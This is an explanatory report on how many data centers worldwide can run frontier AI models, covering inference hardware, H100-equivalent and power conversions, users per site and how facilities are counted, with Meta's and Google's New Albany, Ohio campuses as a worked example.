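# How many facilities can run frontier AI models, and who owns them

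## What a frontier model runs on, and how capacity is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. Companies run these models in data centers on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic. Training produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A service with very many users needs thousands of AI chips, and only a limited number of sites hold that many. Nobody publishes a complete list of these sites, so researchers estimate their number and owners from satellite images, building permits, chip sales and company accounts.

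The number of facilities that can run frontier models matters for safety because a trained model is a set of files, and whoever holds them can start another copy wherever there are enough suitable chips together. The number of such places affects how widely copies of a powerful AI could run, and how many parties would have to monitor that capacity, or switch it off, if a model proved dangerous. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Governments also have an interest in the number of facilities because they treat the chips as strategic goods. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogues AI supercomputers so that policymakers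 can follow resource needs, ownership and national competitiveness.

### How a model answers requests

A trained model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. To answer a request, the chips must hold those numbers in fast memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would require thirteen H100s. Software therefore splits the model across a group of linked chips, which exchange intermediate results as they work. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that data center inference usually ran on a single chip before large language models arrived. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of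 the model's many sub-networks process any given piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 of these experts. The design reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts must still fit in memory.

Chips handle a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, they process the whole input at once and store the results in a working memory called the KV cache. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chips cannot work on the whole answer in parallel, and they must read the parameters and the cache from memory again for every token. The arithmetic units tend to be busy during prefill but spend most of decode waiting for data. The venture capital firm Wing VC, in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, puts decode for a few users at one or two operations per byte loaded, on chips designed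 for two or three hundred.

Operators recover much of that waste by batching. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, says that the system gathers many requests and generates one new token for each at every step. One reading of the parameters then serves the whole batch. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites a result that the benchmark consortium MLCommons published in November 2026, in which Nvidia's newest rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produced about 804 tokens per second with five requests running at once and about 48,900 with 1,536. Total output rose about sixtyfold, but each user's share fell from 161 tokens per second to 32, and at the higher load the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for a first token. One copy of a model can therefore serve well over a thousand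 conversations at once, but the practical number depends on the speed its users will accept.

Batching helps only up to a point because each conversation adds its own cache. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured GPU performance and found that, even at the largest batches that fit, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units) was the main bottleneck, and in one central step of the computation the processor spent over half its cycles waiting for data. These results contradict the common belief that large batches make full use of the chip.

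### Chips, racks and campuses

Five designers account for nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts their combined shipments at roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025. About half came from Nvidia, whose AI chips evolved from graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, Blackwell includes the B200 and B300, and Rubin follows them. Google came second in volume with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it uses mainly in its own data centers. Amazon makes Trainium, AMD makes chips such as the MI300X, and China's Huawei makes the Ascend series, which accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025. Meta and Microsoft also design chips, in far smaller numbers.

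OpenAI has also designed a chip, called Jalapeño. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño beat Nvidia's GB300 on power efficiency and response speed. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* that OpenAI ran the tests itself and compared Jalapeño with a chip Nvidia had already superseded.

A conventional server holds eight GPUs, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. Nvidia's recent NVL72 systems link the 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that software can treat them as a single machine. These racks pair B200 or B300 GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, and the combinations are called GB200 and GB300. A data center building holds hundreds of racks, and several buildings may share a campus and its power supply. The total number of facilities depends on whether neighboring buildings are counted as one facility or several.

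### H100-equivalents

A site with 50,000 chips of one kind may have several times the capacity of a site with 50,000 of another, so analysts convert everything into a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI defines it by peak arithmetic speed:

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing their speed by the H100's, which is nearly two quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that figure, which holds only for "sparse" calculations, where the chip can skip zeros in a fixed pattern. Epoch halves it to get the "dense" speed that applies to most real work. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at dense 8-bit operations, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot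 calculate in 8 bits, Epoch uses their 16-bit speed.

Anyone can compute H100 equivalents (H100e) from public data sheets, but the unit doesn't account for memory. Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate and says they are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. They can be badly misleading for inference. Nvidia's H200 counts as 1 H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has more and faster memory. Nvidia claims the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output when running Meta's Llama 2 70B language model. Guidance from Amazon's cloud division, as reproduced by Nexithon Technologies, puts it only about 9% ahead. Both figures can be right, since the gain depends on the size of the model and the length of the conversations.

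The discrepancy grows with newer hardware. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch that covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on the kind of coding-agent work the index models, but its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Part of the difference comes from how the chips are linked. Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation in the GB300, deliver about 1.9 times as much per GPU in linked groups of 72 as in groups of eight. The storage company WEKA and the cloud firm Nebius also got 3.7 times the output from one eight-GPU server by adding a shared store for cached conversations, though the server's H100e figure did not change. WEKA has a commercial interest in that result.

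Worldwide AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6× (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The trend seems likely to continue with Rubin. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claims that Rubin produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as GB300 racks on agent work. This is a best-case figure from Nvidia's measurement of its own product.

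Measuring sites in H100e therefore understates the difference between old and new ones. GB300s rated at ten thousand H100e could serve many more users than ten thousand actual H100s. The available counts still use H100e because Epoch uses it throughout its data on sites, chip sales and owners, and no inference index yet has comparable coverage.

### From chips to megawatts

Companies seldom disclose how many chips a building holds. They more often disclose its electrical capacity, and outsiders can estimate that capacity from the cooling equipment. Two quantities go by the name of "power", and news reports often fail to say which they mean. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI relates them to the number of chips as follows:

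IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and networking around it, and the factor of 1.14 covers the remaining computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's energy use to that of its computing equipment, normally averaged over time. Epoch's "peak" version compares capacities instead, because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch assumes 1.2 for the largest data center companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

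These formulas and Nvidia's published power ratings give a rough conversion for three chip generations. The facility column assumes a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Chip (year of release) | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e per MW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.32 | 0.9 kW | 340 | 240 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 1.45 kW | 690 | 490 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack (2024) | 2.5 | 2.1 kW | 1,200 | 860 |

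A hundred thousand H100e therefore needs about 145 megawatts of IT power if supplied by H100s and about 83 if supplied by GB200 racks. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 1,400 watts per chip, up from 1,200 for the GB200, with no increase in 8-bit speed, so a megawatt of GB300s provides only about 1,030 H100e, less than a megawatt of GB200s. By Li's index, the GB300 is a much better inference chip than the H100, which again shows that H100e measures little of what Nvidia improved.

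Real sites fall in the expected range. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI use, Epoch AI estimated 147 megawatts of facility power per building after comparing six sources that ranged from 139 to 190. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 megawatts for computing, enough for some 50,000 GPUs in 700 GB200 racks, or about 125,000 H100e. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic and runs on Trainium chips, had roughly 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts, according to a 2026 Epoch AI summary. That is about 640 H100e per megawatt, between the values in the table's H100 and GB200 rows.

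World totals need more care. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a power figure of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e. That is about 1,500 H100e per megawatt, higher than any row of the table. The most likely explanation is that the 10 gigawatts cover only the chips' rated draw. The power figures in Epoch AI's ownership data also cover only the chips, and Epoch AI says a whole data center draws roughly twice as much.

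### The companies involved

Most of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest data center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most of Epoch's figures, Oracle. All but Meta run large clouds, meaning they rent out computing to other firms. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A colocation landlord owns a building with power and cooling and rents space in it to customers who bring their own machines.

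AI labs develop the models, but most independent labs own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies from which OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, was the only big independent lab that owned most of its computing capacity. Some capacity is rented more than once. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. Meta has its own data centers but has also signed contracts for capacity with Google and CoreWeave.

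A hyperscaler's lab also cannot use all the computing capacity its parent owns. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with outside cloud customers and with the rest of Google, which uses AI to select advertisements and write summaries for the search page. Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. A building that could serve a frontier model may therefore be used mostly for other work.

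## What it means for a site to be able to host a frontier model

"Able to host" could mean that a site can run one copy of a frontier model, serve the model to many users, or handle a large part of a leading lab's work, including research and training. Far more sites can run one copy than can handle a large part of a lab's work.

A single-copy site can run at least one copy of the model, which physically requires a group of linked chips with enough memory for the parameters and some users' conversations. A service-scale site has at least 10,000 H100e, and a very large site has at least 100,000. Nothing physical changes at either of these two cut-offs, so another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

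OpenAI's size gives a rough check on the lower cut-off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, used roughly half for inference, and has around one billion users. That comes to about 11 million users per 10,000 H100e of inference capacity. The figure for a frontier model is probably lower, because the user count is more recent than the capacity estimate and some users may get answers from smaller models. Still, 5,000 or 20,000 H100e would also serve millions of users, so either cut-off would fit "a large public" about as well as 10,000 does.

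The higher cut-off, 100,000 H100e, is now a much smaller share of a leading lab's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e in total at the end of 2023. Two years later, 100,000 H100e was about 6% of OpenAI's capacity, 8% of Anthropic's and 16% of that of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. A cut-off equal to OpenAI's entire capacity would by then have been 1.7 million H100e. No known site would meet it, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. A site with 100,000 H100e still matters to a leading lab, but "a large part" of the lab's work now means roughly a tenth.

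### The smallest server that holds a copy

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a good test case because its size is public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot put the parameters online for anyone to download in late July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest open-weight release at the time. The best closed models may be about as big. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 and uses it as a stand-in for them, though the size comparison is an outside estimate.

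Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size they would all take 1,400 gigabytes, but some parts use 16 bits, so the released files total about 1,560. Eight B300 chips have 2,304 gigabytes of memory between them and can hold the model, but eight of the chips in a GB200 rack have about 1,490 and can't. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the open-source project vLLM, whose software runs models, recommends at least eight B300s, eight of AMD's MI355X chips, or sixteen chips of the B200 generation. vLLM's configuration guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), also lists a pair of H200 servers. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, which are not on the list of supported chips, at a rental price of $64 an hour.

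| Group of chips that holds Kimi K3 | Total memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | 2.3 TB | 20 |
| 16 B200 | 3.0 TB | 40 |
| 16 H200 | 2.3 TB | 16 |
| 32 H100 | 2.6 TB | 32 |

H100e doesn't account for memory, so it isn't enough to determine whether a copy of a model fits. Eight B200s amount to more H100e than sixteen H200s, but only the H200s have enough memory to hold Kimi K3. In practice, a model of this size needs a little over 2 terabytes of linked memory, which a single new server provides in late 2026.

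Extra chips mostly let a site serve more users and do little to speed up any one answer. In vLLM's tests, a lone user got 111 tokens per second on eight GB300 chips and 118 on sixteen. Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, raised those speeds to 331 and 370.

Companies that serve many users generally use larger groups of chips. One layout in Nvidia's *Kimi K3* deployment guide has 16 GB300s and another has 48 GB200s, with separate chips for prefill and decode. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more because the model runs more efficiently when more chips can exchange data quickly. Even a group of 64 GB300s is 160 H100e, less than 2% of the service-scale cut-off.

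### How many users 10,000 H100e can serve

Suppose a site reaches the cut-off with GB300s. Each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, so the site needs 4,000 of them. They fill about 55 racks, which need roughly 10 megawatts of IT power.

The most direct published count of users per chip comes from AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing problems in real software projects, and raises the number of simultaneous agents to find how many the hardware can support. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens, and agents typically pause for one second when they use a tool, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. At that load, three quarters of requests ran at 30 tokens per second or faster, and 95% got their first token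 within ten seconds.

DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. If the number of agents falls in proportion, then:

agents per chip = 57.5 × 49 ÷ 104 ≈ 27

agents per site = 4,000 × 27 ≈ 108,000

This estimate assumes that every chip is serving customers at full load, that the sessions resemble those in the test, and that 30 tokens per second is fast enough. A site that keeps a third of its chips in reserve could serve 72,000. The weakest assumption is that the test results can be scaled by parameter count. Kimi K3's larger size leaves less memory for conversations, but most of its layers need less memory per conversation because they keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache.

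Direct measurements of Kimi K3 point to much lower numbers, mainly because they involve longer sessions. The AgentX benchmark replays SemiAnalysis's own sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In its DeepSeek runs, Quilici and colleagues found a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of only 413. SemiAnalysis's *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives 8,047 tokens per second for each GB300 when every user gets 50 tokens per second. Dividing 8,047 by 50 would not give the number of users per chip, because the total includes input tokens, most of which the chips take from the cache. If about one token in 214 is new output, as the two medians suggest, each chip writes about 38 tokens per second, which is less than one user's stream. The whole site would then be writing about 3,000 answers at any moment. That is probably too low, since a few very long outputs raise the average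 well above the median. The site could also hold more sessions, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. CoreWeave tested Kimi K3 with up to 32 agent users on 16 chips, which would be 8,000 users for the site. CoreWeave chose that load, so the chips may be able to handle more.

A third approach starts from the hardware's specifications. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the output of all 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. It times each step by whichever takes longer, the arithmetic or moving the data, and then corrects the results with 111 real benchmark runs. The racks could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Scaling these totals down to 55 racks and dividing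 by 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes, gives about 660,000, 200,000 and 17,000 users.

| Chips that make up 10,000 H100e | Model | Input per request | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Simultaneous users or agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.6 | 8,000 | 35 | 660,000 |
| 4,000 GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.6 | 128,000 | 35 | 17,000 |
| 4,000 GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 27,000 | 30 | 230,000 |
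| 10,000 H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 27,000 | 30 | 14,000 |
| 4,000 GB300 | Kimi K3 (scaled from DeepSeek) | about 27,000 | 30 | 108,000 |
| 4,000 GB300 | Kimi K3 | about 88,000 | 50 | 3,000 or more |

The estimates for these sites differ by a factor of about 200, even though all of the sites have the same H100e. Most of the difference comes from the length of the requests, and much of the rest comes from the age of the chips and the size of the model.

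The speed promised to each user also has a large effect on how many people a chip can serve at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports that a GB200 chip produces 6,234 tokens per second when each user gets 30 per second, but only 1,247 when each gets 150. At the higher speed, the chip produces a fifth as many tokens and each user receives five times as many, so it can serve only about a twenty-fifth as many people at once.

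A site at the cut-off of 10,000 H100e can serve a large public if requests are short or medium-length. If one user in a hundred is waiting for an answer at a given moment, 108,000 simultaneous sessions would support about 11 million regular users, close to the figure from OpenAI's totals. For long coding sessions, 10,000 H100e is more like what one big software company might want for its own engineers.

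### Hard cases

A data center of 2020-era A100s would need about 31,000 of them to reach 10,000 H100e. It could probably hold a copy of Kimi K3 on 32 of those chips, since 32 A100s of the 80-gigabyte version have as much memory as the 32 H100s that Hyperstack used. But vLLM's launch support on Nvidia hardware covered only Hopper and Blackwell, the two generations after the A100, so someone would have to adapt the software.

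The A100 site would probably perform poorly, judging by the newer H200, which supported 1.4 agents per chip in the DeepSeek test, compared with 57.5 for the GB300. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, a GB300 handles 169 times as many tokens per second as an H200 when each user gets 107 tokens per second, but that ratio is misleading because the H200 figure is for about one user at a time and the GB300 figure is for about 48. Nvidia puts the difference at roughly 80 times per megawatt. Software explains part of the gap, since Quilici and colleagues say that neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers have focused on tuning Kimi K3 for Hopper, the H200's chip generation. The A100 site is plausibly a single-copy site, and it only nominally meets the service-scale definition.

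Weak links between groups of chips matter less if a whole copy of the model fits inside one well-linked group. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips that share a copy must exchange data at every expert layer, and SemiAnalysis notes that each user's speed drops sharply if this traffic has to cross the slower network between servers. Kimi K3 doesn't fit in one server of eight B200s, so its traffic has to cross that network. At 110 tokens per second per user, a GB300 in a rack of 72 handles 4.9 times as much as a B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, although the two chips have nearly the same H100e. Some of that advantage comes from the GB300's larger memory. The B300 has the same memory as the GB300 but usually sits in servers of eight, so comparing those two better isolates the effect of the links. At 50 tokens per second per user, the GB300 handles only 32%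 more than the B300.

A site with B300 servers and a mediocre network between them can still serve a frontier model by running one copy in each server. With older chips, the same network could make the service too slow to sell. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues for recording how operators arrange their chips, because the same accelerators can have very different capabilities in different layouts. Public data on sites rarely includes this detail, so a count based on H100e has to include sites with weak networks.

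A site that is fully booked for training also counts, because its owner could switch the same chips to inference. Labs do change how they divide their computing between the two. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used more of its computing for research and training than for inference in 2024, and divided it about evenly in 2025. Training sites therefore belong in an estimate of how many copies of a dangerous model could run, but not in an estimate of how many customers the industry can serve this month.

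Other sites have all the necessary hardware but no access to a closed model's parameters. Their owners can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra unless Anthropic or OpenAI agrees, or someone steals the files. They can run Kimi K3, which is probably of similar size. The three thresholds concern only hardware, not access to parameters. Parameters can spread much faster than data centers can be built. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, every site with suitable servers gained access to it at once. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. At least in that field, a company with enough chips can run something close to the frontier of half a year earlier without an agreement with a leading lab.

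The last case is a service spread over many small sites, which the definition wrongly excludes. A hundred sites with 40 GB300s each would have 10,000 H100e in total, but none would come near the service-scale cut-off. Each could hold several copies of Kimi K3, and separate copies don't need to communicate to answer separate users. The main technical difficulty is that when a conversation moves to chips that don't have its cache, they must process the whole history again. Quilici and colleagues saw this happen even within one system running a smaller model, MiniMax M3. When the cache was divided among groups of chips, the system reused only 29% of earlier input, although 96% was possible. An operator can avoid most of this loss by sending each user to the same site every time. A count of service-scale sites therefore gives the number of places that could each serve a large public alone, but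 there could be more services than that. A company or government that wanted to avoid attention could build one entirely from sites below the cut-off.

### Why the thresholds move

The memory needed for one copy of a model has grown, but so has the memory in a server. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits in an eight-chip H100 server with 640 gigabytes. Kimi K3, the largest open model, is about three times as large, but a B300 server has 3.6 times the memory of the H100 server, so a single up-to-date server has been enough for both models. Owners of H100 servers, which could each hold K2.6, must now link several of them to run K3.

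The service-scale cut-off depends on how much work an H100e can do, which has risen quickly. Li's growth rates of 4.6 times a year for agent work and 2.6 times for 8-bit computing imply that the average H100e in the world's stock could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start. About 5,700 H100e could then do the work that took 10,000 a year earlier. A site that keeps its old chips gets none of the gain from new hardware, but it can still benefit from better software, such as the speculative decoding that tripled Kimi K3's speed for a single user.

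Larger models alone can cancel that gain. In May 2026 the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.6, and by the end of July Moonshot had released one 2.8 times as large. The compute needed per token depends more on the number of active parameters than on the total, but the active number also varies widely between models. Under the scaling assumption above, moving from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Kimi K3 cuts the number of agents per chip by more than half, more than offsetting a year's improvement in the average H100e.

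Longer tasks probably matter even more. In Epoch AI's model, output falls fortyfold as the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. That overstates the drop for agents, because the model assumes every input is processed from scratch, while real coding agents reuse more than 95% of theirs. Even so, demand is growing fast. Nvidia cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, showing that the average prompt grew about fourfold and that an agent request used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Epoch AI found that total tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, were growing about tenfold a year. It estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year for a model and context of fixed size. The tenfold figure overstates the growth in each person's needs because it includes new users and traffic to small models.

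The hardware needed for chatting with a model of constant size is falling each year, so a cut-off of 10,000 H100e is becoming stricter than necessary for that use. But the evidence suggests that long tasks on the largest available model require increasing amounts of hardware, and that the cut-off is already lenient for them. Because agents account for a growing share of use, a fixed cut-off is more likely to overstate than to understate the number of sites that can serve a frontier model to many users.

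## What counts as one facility

The number of sites above any cut-off also depends on where one site ends and the next begins. The City of New Albany's *New Albany Data Centers* counts more than 40 facilities, operated by 15 companies, in that one Ohio city near Columbus. Epoch AI covers only seven AI data centers in all of Ohio. The city includes every kind of data center, even one that Discover Financial Services runs for its own business (City of New Albany, *Data Center Basics*). Epoch AI looks for large concentrations of AI chips, and it may treat a group of buildings as one site.

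### The units, applied to New Albany

Companies differ on whether each building is a separate data center. *About our Data*, from the commercial directory Data Center Map, gives the example of a four-building campus, which some operators would advertise as one data center and others as four. The directory also accepts a few rooms within a building as a facility if they hold at least ten cabinets.

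A campus is a group of data center buildings on the same site, usually with one operator. A cluster is a set of chips networked so they can work on the same job. It may fill part of a building or span several campuses.

A cloud region is a unit of service. Customers choose a region, and the cloud company decides which buildings run their workloads. Amazon Web Services' *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a location with several Availability Zones. Each zone has one or more data centers with their own power and networking.

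"Hyperscale data center" has no single definition. Some people use it for very large buildings. In an interview with the Ohio radio station WYSU (2026), João Ferreira of the University of Virginia compared their size to that of five to seven Walmarts. The market research firm Synergy Research Group defines it by operator instead, and counts the large data centers of 21 cloud and internet companies. That is a much wider group than the five hyperscalers in Epoch AI's ownership figures.

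Meta's Prometheus is the largest AI project in New Albany. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of weatherproof tents, traditional buildings and colocation halls along the full length of the city's business park. Meta owns the AI chips, but the colocation company QTS owns one of the buildings, and another colocation company, Vantage, has three under construction. Epoch AI's timeline has 18 buildings in operation from November 30, 2026, with about 770,000 H100e, and 27 buildings by 2028. The November figure is less certain than the earlier ones because, although drone video from August showed four tents running, Epoch AI added the latest eight based on documents about when two gas power plants would be ready.

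Google's New Albany campus is directly across the road from Meta's. Measured AI's newsletter article *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* lists six operating Google data centers in New Albany, four in Columbus and one in Lancaster, plus four under construction across the area. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* lists only four operating buildings in New Albany. The most likely reason for the difference is that Google opened its first data center there in 2019, while Epoch AI mostly limits its database to data centers that opened in 2024 or later.

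| Unit | Meta in New Albany | Google in central Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 18 operating, 27 planned in total | 11 operating, 15 with those under construction |
| Campus | 1 | 3 operating, 1 under construction |
| Epoch AI site | 1 | 3 |
| Cluster | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud region | None | 1, with three zones |

The count of one campus for Meta follows Data Center Map's *Meta Prometheus Campus*, which lists the campus as a single entry and the buildings inside it as separate entries. Google uses the broadest unit. Its *Central Ohio, Ohio*, an older company page, lists Columbus, Lancaster and New Albany as one location.

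Amazon and Microsoft also have land in New Albany. Baxtel's directory entry *Amazon* describes five data centers on 85 of the 439 acres the company bought along Beech and Miller roads. The directory lists the first as operational, and Amazon has until the end of 2030 to finish the group. Microsoft has no working data center on its site. According to Microsoft's *New Albany datacenter construction update*, early construction works were complete in October 2026, after nearly two years of clearing, grading and foundation work. Microsoft's site would therefore count as a planned site but not as a place that can run a model.

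Amazon, Google and Meta all operate hyperscale data centers in New Albany, so there are at least three. Synergy does not state in its public releases whether it counts a campus of six buildings as one data center or six. If each building counts, Meta and Google alone could bring the number close to thirty.

### Epoch AI's rule and its hard cases

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, contain AI hardware, and share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. "Near" usually means less than 10 km apart, though Epoch AI sets no hard limit. The buildings do not have to be networked together.

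The ownership condition explains why Prometheus is one site and Google's campus across the road is another. The two gas plants that supply Meta's southern and northern tents are about 7 km apart, so parts of Meta's site are much farther from each other than from Google's chips. Separating the campuses by owner is reasonable if the aim is to find out who controls the capacity, because Google cannot run its models on Meta's chips. Someone studying the risk of a regional power failure would probably count them as one site.

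The choice between hardware owner and facility operator is arbitrary. QTS owns Building 5 of Prometheus, but the building is part of Meta's site if the rule uses the hardware owner. If the rule uses the facility operator, and assuming that QTS also runs the building, it could belong to a QTS site along with any neighboring halls that QTS rents to other customers. Applying both conditions at once could join rival companies into one site because they have the same landlord. Epoch AI went by hardware owner at Prometheus. The "owner" field in its database also refers to the company that owns the AI hardware, which may not own or run the facility.

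The same approach produces some very small sites. Globaia (2026), a website that republished Epoch AI's data in September, includes an xAI site in Atlanta that occupies only part of a shared QTS building. The site has 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 older A100s, or 11,470 H100e. Prometheus, which also counts as one site, has about 67 times as much capacity.

Distance matters most for Google. Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* lists 332,000 H100e at that site, Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* lists 130,000, and the New Albany site has 324,000. Epoch AI counts the three separately because they are all well over 10 km apart. Together they would have 786,000 H100e and rank fourth in Epoch AI's database, just ahead of Prometheus. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis combines Google's Columbus-area campuses, because companies increasingly train models across several campuses,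 and ranks them as one of the two largest groups in the world.

A cluster has no natural boundary, however. Measured AI reports that Google can train its Gemini models across its Ohio, Iowa and Nebraska clusters, since its software and private fiber links let distant buildings share a job. If buildings that can share a job count as one facility, the clusters in all three states could be a single facility. The links matter much less for inference, since separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. Epoch AI's decision to ignore networking is therefore a weakness for questions about training, but it matters little when counting places that can serve a model.

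Counting buildings instead of sites would change the total much more. Dividing each increase in Epoch AI's timeline for Prometheus by the number of new tents gives about 29,000 H100e per tent, so each of the twelve operating tents is above the service-scale cut-off of 10,000. At Google New Albany, the same method gives 34,000 H100e for the first building and 156,000 for the fourth, which would be a very large site by itself. Meta and Google have two service-scale sites in New Albany under Epoch AI's rule, but would have about 22 if every building counted.

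### What the industry counts include

Published totals for data centers range from about a hundred to more than thirteen thousand, mainly because they cover different things. Data Center Map has the largest, with 13,525 listings from 3,515 operators. It lists a campus and each data center on it separately, and it includes planned facilities and land that companies hold for future construction, so the total is not a count of working data centers. Its website uses a separate count of unique facilities to avoid the duplication.

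Counts for the United States alone also disagree. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) gives 6,561 projects in the database of LandGate, a land data company. Of these, 3,045 are not yet operating, which leaves about 3,500 that are. *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the U.S* (ABI Research, 2026) counts 2,396 operating data centers. Growth between the two dates may explain part of the gap, but a difference of over a thousand more likely comes from what each source counts as one facility and the minimum size it includes.

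The best-known worldwide count of large data centers comes from Synergy Research Group. Its *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* lists 1,360 at the end of 2025, including buildings the operators lease as well as those they own. The total was 1,297 one quarter earlier, according to Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025), and 1,136 at the end of 2024.

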